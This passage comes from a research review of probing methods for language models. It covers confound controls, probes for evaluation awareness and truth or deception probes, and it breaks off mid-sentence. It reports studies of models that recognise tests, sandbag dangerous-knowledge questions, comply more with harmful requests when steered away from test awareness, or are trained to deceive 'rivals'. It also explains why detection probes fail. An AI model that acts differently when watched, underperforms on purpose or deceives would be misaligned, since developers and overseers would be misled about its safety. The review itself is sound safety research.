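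An extreme case shows how such a leak can work. Whitening starts by subtracting the mean, which makes the 48 vectors add up to zero, so the one left out equals minus the sum of the others. If the researcher centres the labels in the same way, the missing label also equals minus the sum of the others. For a linear model $w$ that fits the 47 training labels exactly,

$$w \cdot x_{48} = -\sum_{i=1}^{47} w \cdot x_i = -\sum_{i=1}^{47} y_i = y_{48}.$$

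The prediction is perfect even if the labels are random.

In the final study, Li, Wu and Cui fitted both the whitening and the probe on 5,062 sentences and tested them on 539 others. On the test sentences, whitening changed the length-adjusted correlation by +0.005 for one embedding model, −0.04 for a second and −0.11 for a third.

Held-out examples do not rule out a nuisance that they share with the training examples. For example, a rule that long names are countries also works for the held-out pair Ukraine and Kyiv. A test on a relation that the method has never seen is harder to pass by accident. One could fit LDA on nine relations and check whether the pairs of a tenth also line up. Success would be good evidence of structure in the model, but failure would be ambiguous, because LDA keeps only the directions that separate the first nine.

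*Meaning Contracts* describes a similar test of whitening. Its dataset expresses 40 ideas, such as "hot", in five languages, with both literal translations and freer rewordings. After whitening, literal translations were the closest pairs, sentences about different ideas came next, and free rewordings of the same idea were the farthest apart. When the covariance matrix came from sentences about other ideas or topics, literal translations were still the closest pairs in all 92 configurations. The full order held in only 41 of them, though the overlaps in the others were small. The closeness of literal translations is therefore much more robust than the rest of the order.

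### An outside criterion

A result is more convincing if it also improves a measure that played no part in the fitting, as when Timkey and van Schijndel used human ratings of word similarity to test standardisation. For the removal of top principal components, *Meaning Contracts* uses translation. Given a sentence in one language, the nearest of 40 candidates in another language should express the same idea, which would happen 2.5% of the time by chance. Halfway through the network, a depth chosen in advance, removing the top components changed the success rate as follows:

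| Model | Raw activations | Top components removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 17.5% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 34.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.0% | 33.0% |

The removed components were not fitted to the translations, so the information that links a sentence to its translation was probably already in the activations. The components mostly encoded properties such as the language of the sentence, which is a nuisance when searching across languages. Removing them might not help with a task in a single language.

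A nuisance can also affect the outside criterion itself. Translations of long sentences tend to be long, and people may rate two words as similar partly because both are common. Better results on such a criterion can show that a change is useful, but the gain may not come from meaning.

### Matched stimuli

Matching controls for a known nuisance by comparing only examples in which it is the same. Li, Wu and Cui needed matching because longer sentences usually contain more propositions. On their test sentences, the number of tokens alone had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' count of propositions. Probes on three embedding models reached 0.83, 0.77 and 0.79, so two of the three did worse than counting tokens.

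They first adjusted for length with partial correlation, which measures how strongly two quantities are related once the part that a third predicts has been subtracted from both. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between the probe's prediction and the target, and $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$ are their correlations with length, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

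Suppose the prediction and the target each have a correlation of 0.8 with length. If their correlation with each other is 0.64, the partial correlation controlling for length is 0, so length could explain all of the raw correlation. If the raw correlation is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.44. Li, Wu and Cui found partial correlations of 0.40 to 0.49 for the probes. A program that estimates the number of ideas from parts of speech had a raw correlation of 0.66, but its partial correlation was −0.18.

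Partial correlation removes only the relationship that the regression can fit, which here is a linear one between ranks. Comparing sentences of the same length controls for length without assuming the form of that relationship. Among pairs with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions, the probes picked the sentence with more propositions 67% to 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. The embeddings therefore contain some information about propositions beyond length. However, the probes could still be using another surface property, such as the number of commas, because the pairs match only on length.

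Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, used a simpler form of matching. They found that rare and specific words change a model's answers more than common ones. Because such words also tend to split into more tokens, the researchers repeated the analysis using only two-token words and reached the same conclusion.

Matching is also possible when the nuisance is correlated with the property under study. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models process rare and common tokens differently. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, and the researchers looked for circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce most of a model's performance. Rare tokens tend to be longer, so the researchers gave every frequency band the same distribution of character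 lengths.

The circuits still differed between bands, and those for rarer tokens were larger. But connections found only in one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. In models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Extracting a circuit several times from the same band also gave different connections each time. Length could not explain the differences between bands, but the differences did not show that the model performed a different computation for each band. The test could reliably detect only advantages of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points or more, so it could have missed smaller ones.

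### What matching costs

Matching discards most of the data, because the 539 test sentences form about 145,000 pairs and only 2,341 of these have equal lengths and different numbers of propositions. The longest tenth of the sentences range from 48 to 98 tokens, which means few of them can have a partner of exactly the same length. The probes also did worst on these sentences, underestimating the number of propositions by 1.5 to 2.3 on average. The result for matched pairs therefore provides little evidence about very long sentences.

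Bayat Makou and colleagues began with 26,863 whole-word tokens and kept 703 in each of four frequency bands. The rarest band had only 97 suitable tokens, so they left it out of the main analysis and studied it separately without matching. In a second task, on subject-verb agreement, they could match length for only three bands. Conclusions from the matched data apply best to the middle of the frequency range, although one would most expect very rare words to be processed differently.

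Writing new sentences avoids some of this loss but can make the text less natural. *Meaning Contracts* equalised token length by hand in one of its datasets, which made some of the phrasing awkward. Removing the oddest sentences did not change the main conclusions.

Statistical removal keeps all the data but may not remove all of the confound. In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) compared removal with balancing on the same brain scans, which came from a study of about 1,200 adolescents. They used the scans to predict binge drinking by age 22. The confounds were sex and recruitment site. The scans predicted both, and both predicted drinking.

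Confound regression removed the linear effect of sex and site from the scan features, but nonlinear classifiers could sometimes still identify sex and site from those features. Counterbalancing leaves the features alone and changes the sample so that sex and site no longer predict drinking. When Rane and colleagues counterbalanced by dropping participants from the larger groups, they lost roughly 100 to 250 training examples, and the prediction of drinking from the scans was no longer statistically significant. When they repeated participants from the smaller groups in the training data, sex and site again predicted drinking no better than chance, but the prediction from the scans remained significant.

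The loss of significance therefore probably came from the smaller sample, as Rane and colleagues suggest, rather than from removing the confounds. But repeating participants adds no new information about the smaller groups, so a classifier may overfit to a few unusual people. Language researchers have an advantage because they can usually write or collect more examples of the rare combinations.

### Intervening on the running model

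All of these checks could pass for a pattern that the model never uses. To find out whether a direction affects a model's behaviour, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on prompt $B$ but replace part of an activation with its value from prompt $A$. For a single direction $v$, the new activation is

$$h_B + \big(v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B\big)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching in the component along a direction $v$ from a run on prompt $A$ can make a model answer as though it had read $A$, even when $v$ does not carry the relevant information.

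Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns the number $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first value is disconnected, since it varies with the input but never affects the output. The second is dormant. It would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0, so the output depends only on the third value.

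Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant values, changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\cdot 2+1 = 5$, the same as for a real input of 5, although the patch did not change the third value, which normally carries the signal. The difference between the inputs came from the disconnected value, and the patch moved it into the dormant one, which is never 2 on a real input.

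Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", where the answer is "Anna". They searched for directions that encode which name comes first, then patched along them between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model choose "Tom". One direction was in an MLP layer, which processes each token separately and which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The other was in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. In the table, a drop of 100% means the two names have become equally likely on average.

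| What they patched | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer also replaces the component along the direction, yet it did not move the model towards the other name. This suggests that the direction does not normally carry the signal. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of its effect, as expected if it worked through a dormant pathway. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect under the same test.

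*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that these are illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that distributed representations naturally include disconnected parts, which cannot affect the output, so a test that removes those parts can reject a faithful direction. In the copying network, for example, removing the disconnected part of the third hidden value's direction makes patching from 5 into 1 give 1.8 instead of 5.

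That figure depends on a detail of the calculation. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the line the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. But the test also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so it cannot distinguish the two directions in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles.

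The other objections in the reply concern the experiments. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4% of answers as a failure to find any structure, especially since GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. The preference score can also fall by half without changing an answer, for example when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that accounts for half of the shift still matters. In a factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues had fitted and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may just produce the answer it was fitted to produce, which fails the held-out check.

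Both papers support requiring more evidence than a changed output. A patch is better evidence if it works on unseen prompts and if replacing the whole component has a similar effect. Deleting a nuisance direction requires similar care because it can also produce activations that never occur with real text.

### How the removal methods fare

| Check | LDA | Removing top components | Standardisation | Whitening |
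|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null baseline | Not reported | Passed for matching translations | Not reported | Passed for word categories; incomplete for hierarchies |
| Held-out examples or unseen concepts | Not reported | Less relevant, as it uses no labels | Less relevant, as it uses no labels | Passed for word categories; mixed for sentence meaning |
| Outside criterion | Not reported | Passed for translations; mixed for word vectors | Passed in most layers | Failed for transfer between languages |
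| Matched stimuli | Not reported | Not reported for the ordering by meaning | Not reported | No gain for proposition counts |
| Intervention | Not reported | Not done for the ordering by meaning | Partly passed | Partly passed for word categories |

Standardisation has the best record for its complexity, because it brought similarity scores closer to human ratings without using those ratings. The intervention evidence from Timkey and van Schijndel is weaker, since their method of deleting coordinates may have understated the effect. Repeating the ratings test with word pairs matched on frequency would show how much of the improvement reflects meaning.

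The evidence for removing top components is good for translations, but the results depend on how many are removed. *Meaning Contracts* counted the layers in which all sentences about the same idea were closer on average than those about related ideas, which were closer than those on different topics. With up to three components removed, the only layers with this order under cosine similarity were two raw layers in Gemma. Gemma had 12 such layers after removing four components, 6 after removing six, and 17 after removing ten. Timkey and van Schijndel's mixed results with seven components are another reason not to rely on a fixed number.

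Whitening has been tested the most, and the results vary by claim. The evidence is good for Park and colleagues' word categories, but weaker for their claim that levels of a hierarchy are at right angles, which they did not test against arbitrary parent categories. Whitening has done poorly as a general correction. It did not reliably help transfer concepts between languages, and it did not improve comparisons of equally long sentences, where the largest embedding model's accuracy fell from 71% to 66%. It also reversed an ordering in *Meaning Contracts*, where free rewordings of one idea are closer together than sentences on different topics after removing the top components, but farther apart after whitening. Whitening magnifies the low-variance directions along which rewordings differ, so which pairs count as similar depends partly on the choice of distance.

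LDA has the weakest record on these checks, since Li and colleagues report none of them for their parallelograms and trapezoids, although Feucht and colleagues' word arithmetic suggests that the hidden structure may be real. The easiest checks to add would be shuffled relation labels and new word pairs. Matching pairs on their change in length would not control for every distractor, because Li and colleagues could not link some distractors to any clear linguistic property that pairs could be matched on.

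## Do evaluation-awareness probes detect testing or the format of tests?

Developers test a language model before release to find out how it will behave in deployment. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from deployment. A model that recognises a test could refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise fulfil. It could also deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

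A model's own statements are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking also hints to the model that it may have been tested.

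Researchers have therefore tried to use probes to read evaluation awareness from activations. But tests look different from ordinary requests. They often have answer options, labels and fixed phrasing, so a probe may detect only the format of a prompt.

### The first probes and the scaling claim

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their main probe from questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each paired once with "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activation at the answer token. The probe's direction is the average activation for answers that indicate a test minus the average for answers that indicate deployment. To score a new prompt, they averaged the component of each token's activation along this direction.

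On prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each labeled as test or deployment, the probe at layer 23 had an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. Length or punctuation alone therefore cannot explain the result, but the baselines don't cover other aspects of format, such as a multiple-choice layout. Nguyen and colleagues also chose layer 23 by its score on these prompts, so 0.816 is probably somewhat too high.

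Nguyen and colleagues' examples suggest that format matters. Prompts that the probe classed as tests often had more structure, and the probe misclassified some real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems. It also classed as tests 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading scenario, 94.2% in a sandbagging dataset and 80.6% in a role-playing dataset. They took this to suggest that models may recognise many deception tests as artificial. But if the probe detects format, the figures show only that these prompts are formatted like tests.

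In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues extended the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used the same 203 training questions and 400 test prompts, and measured how far the AUROC of each model's best layer was from 0.5. This distance increased with model size, roughly as a power law, across four model families.

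The sample left out Qwen models, whose scores did not increase with size. Chaudhary and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. Taking each model's best layer also slightly favours large models, which usually have more layers. GPT-OSS-20B's score depended heavily on the chat template, the markup that surrounds a user's message. Two alternative templates gave much lower peaks than the default, an early sign that formatting affects these probes.

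Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 11 other models and found no steady increase with model size. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. When Manek asked that model to classify the same prompts, 50.8% of its usable answers were correct, about what guessing would give. The power law is therefore not a general rule, though it may still hold in the original study's four model families, which Manek did not retest.

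### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from its context, meaning whether it comes from a test or from deployment. The study used four groups of prompts, so that each context appeared in each format:

- **Test questions in benchmark format** came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, school science and maths.
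- **User requests in conversational format** were the opening messages of ChatGPT conversations in a public collection called ShareGPT.
- **User requests in benchmark format** were ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova left out messages that did not suit either form.
- **Test prompts in conversational format** were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

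The original test questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. To stop a probe from using length, Devbunova divided the test questions into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages for each bin. This left 1,076 of each.

The probes were logistic classifiers on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and conversational requests, so format and context were perfectly correlated in its training data. A second probe was trained on 80% of the prompts in all four groups and tested on the remaining 20%. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

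| Prompts | Correct answer | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified requests almost entirely by format, with an error of 94.3% to 94.6% on the reformatted requests at every layer in the detailed results. Tone had little effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote requests in formal, academic language without changing their layout, the probe classed almost none of them as tests. Some early rewrites mistakenly contained filled-in answers, which made the effect of format look smaller than it was. Removing those answers raised the error from 55–70% to about 94%.

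This is strong evidence against measuring evaluation awareness with a probe trained on benchmark questions and chat messages. It doesn't show that Llama lacks evaluation awareness, and Devbunova doesn't claim this. Format separated the two training groups so well that a classifier would have used it even if the activations also encoded context. The result also doesn't apply directly to the probe by Nguyen and colleagues, who kept the format constant during training by comparing two answers to the same question.

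### What the second probe may have learned

Training on all four groups breaks the correlation between format and label, much as balanced labels helped Klein's probes and LEACE. The second probe's errors fell sharply, and Devbunova concludes that it learned context. However, its training and test prompts have the same sources, so it may have learned which dataset each prompt came from.

The MuTual result makes this explanation plausible. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue, which has little in it to indicate a test, so the standard probe's score of 0% is not clearly a mistake. The second probe's score of 100% is easier to explain by the style of MuTual's dialogues than by context. Length could also have helped, since the MuTual lines are shorter than the ShareGPT requests and Devbunova did not match the two groups for length. In the benchmark format, the probe could have distinguished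 DeepSeek-V3's rewrites from the original questions by their wording.

Results on other datasets also favour this explanation. Devbunova applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. A probe that had learned a general concept of testing should have classified at least some as tests, unless the model itself represents them as requests from real users.

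A null baseline could help decide between the two explanations. The four groups can form two pairs by context, by format, or diagonally. The diagonal split would put benchmark questions with ShareGPT requests, and MuTual lines with reformatted requests. It could serve as the baseline because it has no useful meaning. If the activations encoded only format and context, each as its own direction, the four groups would form a parallelogram, and a linear probe could not separate its opposite corners. If each source had its own signature, the probe could learn the diagonal split too. Devbunova reports neither this test nor one that leaves a whole source out of training.

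### The same prompts in other models

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 32 open models to classify each of Devbunova's prompts as test or deployment. The best AUROC was 0.622, compared with 0.714 for the best model on ordinary chat transcripts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 on the transcripts to 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. The models' own judgements therefore also depended largely on format.

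They also used Nguyen and colleagues' method to fit probes that separate contrasting prompts, and tested them on Devbunova's prompts in ten Gemma models. The training data did not include the four sources, so the probes could not have learned to recognise them. The best layers had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, which is some evidence of a signal beyond format. But the average over layers was only 0.46 to 0.60, and choosing the best layer after the test inflates the result. A single score for all the prompts also doesn't show whether the probes separate tests from requests within one format.

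An exploratory analysis of SAE features in the smallest Gemma 3 model found no clear feature for testing. The features closest to the probe's direction mostly represented digits, capital letters and other formatting. One exception had an average strength of 12.3 on the original benchmark questions and at most 1.7 on user requests in benchmark format. It was almost inactive on the MuTual lines (0.04), so it tracked neither format nor testing in general.

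Nayan and colleagues argue that the models nevertheless have a representation of testing that does not depend on format. A probe trained on the Situational Awareness Dataset kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after they changed the prompts, while the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. However, in the variants they report for this probe, they added the same instructions to both test and deployment prompts, so any original difference in format or wording between the two groups would have remained.

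Larger models seem better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or deployment and found AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89. This method uses no probe, but it has its own confound. Every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like deployment, and the identity of the model that wrote a deployment transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. The test and deployment transcripts also differed in format, so the results show that models can tell them apart but not how they do it.

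### Labels that do not come from the dataset

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) controlled for format during training by using 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in phrases such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator". In six models, the resulting direction separated honesty-test prompts from real chat messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The test prompts still differed from the chat messages in topic, style and length. If the direction overlaps with a direction for format, those differences could have raised the AUROC even though the training pairs were matched.

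The probe's scores also barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than for random directions. This is weak evidence against the probe, though, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to signal when it believed it was being tested. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer when they believe they are under evaluation. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests in its reasoning. The researchers could then label each prompt by whether the model added the symbol, rather than by where the prompt came from.

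The model relied heavily on format. It added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU but only 5.0% on HarmBench, where the prompts are plain requests. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the MMLU rate fell to 0.1% even though the question format was unchanged, so the model was not relying on format alone. Format appears to be one of the cues the model uses to infer that it is being tested, so it is partly legitimate evidence and not simply an error. Training may have strengthened this link, because the training examples included the symbol for benchmark prompts and omitted it for chat messages.

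Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether ten probes, fitted on the original Qwen model, could predict the symbol. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets and did no better than chance on two of them. The direction from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used had a median of 0.485. It reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but every prompt there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The fine-tuning may have changed the activations and made the probes less accurate, so these results could understate their accuracy on an unmodified model.

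### Steering and changes in behaviour

Steering can show whether a direction affects a model even if the probe's labels are unreliable. Adding the direction from the 16 pairs to several layers of Donnelly and colleagues' model raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. Subtracting it cut the rate on real chat messages from 14.8% to 0.9%. The direction can therefore influence the model's judgement even if it is a poor way to read that judgement. An intervention can change an output through a direction that does not normally carry the signal, as Makelov and colleagues showed for patching.

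Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, used a judge model to label passages in the written reasoning of three models where they considered whether the user was testing them. A probe separated these passages from others with 93% to 95% accuracy, but it may partly detect words such as "testing", which often appear in such passages. In QwQ-32B, editing the weights along the probe's direction raised the share of responses that showed test awareness from 17.7% to 57.9%, or lowered it to 0.8%.

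The effect of steering on harmful behaviour varied between models and tasks. Steering Qwen3-32B away from awareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks with realistic details. Evaluators fear this pattern, in which a model behaves worse when it shows less awareness of a test. On harmful tasks with obviously fictitious details, however, steering towards awareness made models more likely to comply.

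Nayan and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied more when they steered it towards evaluation. The success rate of harmful requests rose by 7.5 percentage points, while a random vector lowered it by 2.5. Steering towards deployment reduced the model's AUROC for recognising tests from 0.676 to 0.601, but a random vector reduced it to 0.608, which contradicts their report that random vectors reproduced none of their steering effects.

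Steering with the probe by Nguyen and colleagues had little effect. They instructed Llama to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. An SAE feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, close to the 25% from the best feature they tried, so steering that recovers accuracy may have little to do with awareness of tests.

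Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, instead rewrote the prompts for 371 role-playing scenarios so that Nguyen and colleagues' probe scored them as more like deployment. Deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points across six models. But the rewriting also removed headings and labels, and sometimes changed the task. In one original prompt, the model had to play an employee spreading rumours about a colleague. In the new version, a user asked for advice on spreading them. A model might refuse to give that advice for reasons unrelated to whether it detects a test.

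Nayan and colleagues added simple statements about the context to harmful requests, leaving the requests themselves unchanged, and measured how often 35 models complied. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Since the two statements had nearly the same effect, the first drop is not good evidence that the models complied less because they recognised a test.

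## Do truth and deception probes detect dishonesty or its surface signs?

Probes for truth and deception can rely on surface signs too, such as the word "not" or the tone of role-play. Researchers use a truth probe to tell whether a statement is true, and a deception probe to tell whether a model's answer is dishonest. A model that writes that Paris is in Egypt because it was told to answer wrongly has stated a falsehood without deceiving anyone.

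### Evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They used simple statements that the models could almost certainly judge, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They patched activations between prompts that differed in one city name and found that the activations at the end of a statement strongly influenced whether the model labelled it true. They fitted their probes to those activations.

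In the two larger models, true and false statements separated along the first two principal components. Each dataset followed a fixed template, so little besides truth varied. In the smallest model, number comparisons clustered by surface features instead, such as whether they contained "eighty".

Transfer between topics provides better evidence. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The two kinds of statement share little wording, but in both, true sentences may also be more probable text than false ones.

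To test this explanation, Marks and Tegmark measured how truth correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to each statement:

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| City is in country | 0.85 |
| City is not in country | −0.63 |
| Spanish word means English word | 0.95 |
| Spanish word does not mean English word | −0.89 |

They also trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in a likely or unlikely token. These probes worked on the ordinary Spanish statements but did worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements tend to be false. The models therefore encode something about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

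Negation also exposes a second confound, which Marks and Tegmark call close association. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $a$ be +1 if the city and country it names are closely associated and −1 if they are not. Then $a=t$ in ordinary statements but $a=-t$ in negated ones, since "Paris is not in France" is false even though Paris and France are closely associated. A probe with the score $\alpha t + \beta a$ gives $(\alpha+\beta)\,t$ on every ordinary statement, so training on those alone cannot separate $\alpha$ from $\beta$. On negated statements the score becomes $(\alpha-\beta)\,t$, which ranks false statements above true ones if $\beta > \alpha$. Adding negated statements to the training data means that $a$ no longer always equals $t$. When Marks and Tegmark did this, accuracy improved, mainly on negated Spanish statements.

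Their design responded to Levinstein and Herrmann's 2023 criticism that existing truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not".

Marks and Tegmark then intervened on the model by adding a probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model treats false statements as confidently as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse). In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference between the average activations for true and false city statements, including negated ones, scored 0.85 on false Spanish statements and 0.97 on true ones. A logistic probe trained on the same city data scored 0.33 and 0.52. However, the difference between the averages for likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and likelihood almost coincide in ordinary Spanish statements, so this intervention separates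 the two less well than the transfer tests do. Repeating it on the negated Spanish statements would be more informative.

The statements were also uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark accept that their probes might detect what people commonly believe.

Models may learn some such distinction because it helps them predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so distinguishing the two kinds of text helps the model predict later tokens. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

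### Perfect aliasing

When two labels agree on every training example, the training data cannot show whether a probe detects truth or something associated with it. Farquhar and colleagues raised a related problem in 2023 for methods that search for a model's knowledge without labels. Jayabahu (2026) studied a supervised version in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, with a sentence such as "The access flag is currently set to 1". A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value, and the model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to values changes at random, so the letter alone does not reveal the bit.

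With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are the same. Training a probe to predict either one produces the same probe, because the activations and labels are identical. These data therefore cannot show which of the two the probe reads, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. If the model makes no mistakes, its actual output also matches the labels, so the probe could be reading that instead.

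With a rival, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$, so for any probe trained on allies alone,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1.$$

A probe that scores near 0 for truth on rival prompts is therefore an almost perfect detector of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu compared such probes with others trained on both allies and rivals, using the true bit as the label throughout:

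| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth, trained on allies | AUROC for truth, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives rivals one fixed answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
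| Mistral-7B, gives rivals one fixed answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

All scores come from the final layer on held-out rival prompts. A linear probe could still read the bit in Gemma, so the 0.006 does not mean that training had taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it. Aliasing does not always cause a reversal. The models in the last two rows gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probes trained on allies still ranked the bit fairly well.

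Testing on ordinary held-out data would not have exposed the problem. For one version of the prompt, two probes on Llama-3.1-8B both classified held-out ally prompts perfectly, but on the same set of rival prompts, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The perfect scores may partly reflect more training data, since the probes trained on both roles had about twice as many examples and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The prompt also states the bit, so a probe may just be detecting a copy of it that the model retained. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both roles scored at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But in a repeat of that experiment the model deceived rivals only 55% of the time, and no model that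 deceived reliably has passed the harder test.

Adding the direction from the better probe also had little effect on the rewarded Gemma model's behaviour, making at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths Jayabahu tried. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they have not yet caught lying.

### Stress tests of deception probes

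Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, did train their probes on both kinds of behaviour by contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. Jayabahu reports that the probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out cases of strategic deception. The result is strong because the test scenarios differed from the training data.

The contrast creates another alias, though. The label records whether the instruction called for deception, while the intended target is whether the model lied. If the model lies at a rate $d_h$ under honest instructions and $d_d$ under deceptive ones, and both instructions are equally common, the two labels agree in a share

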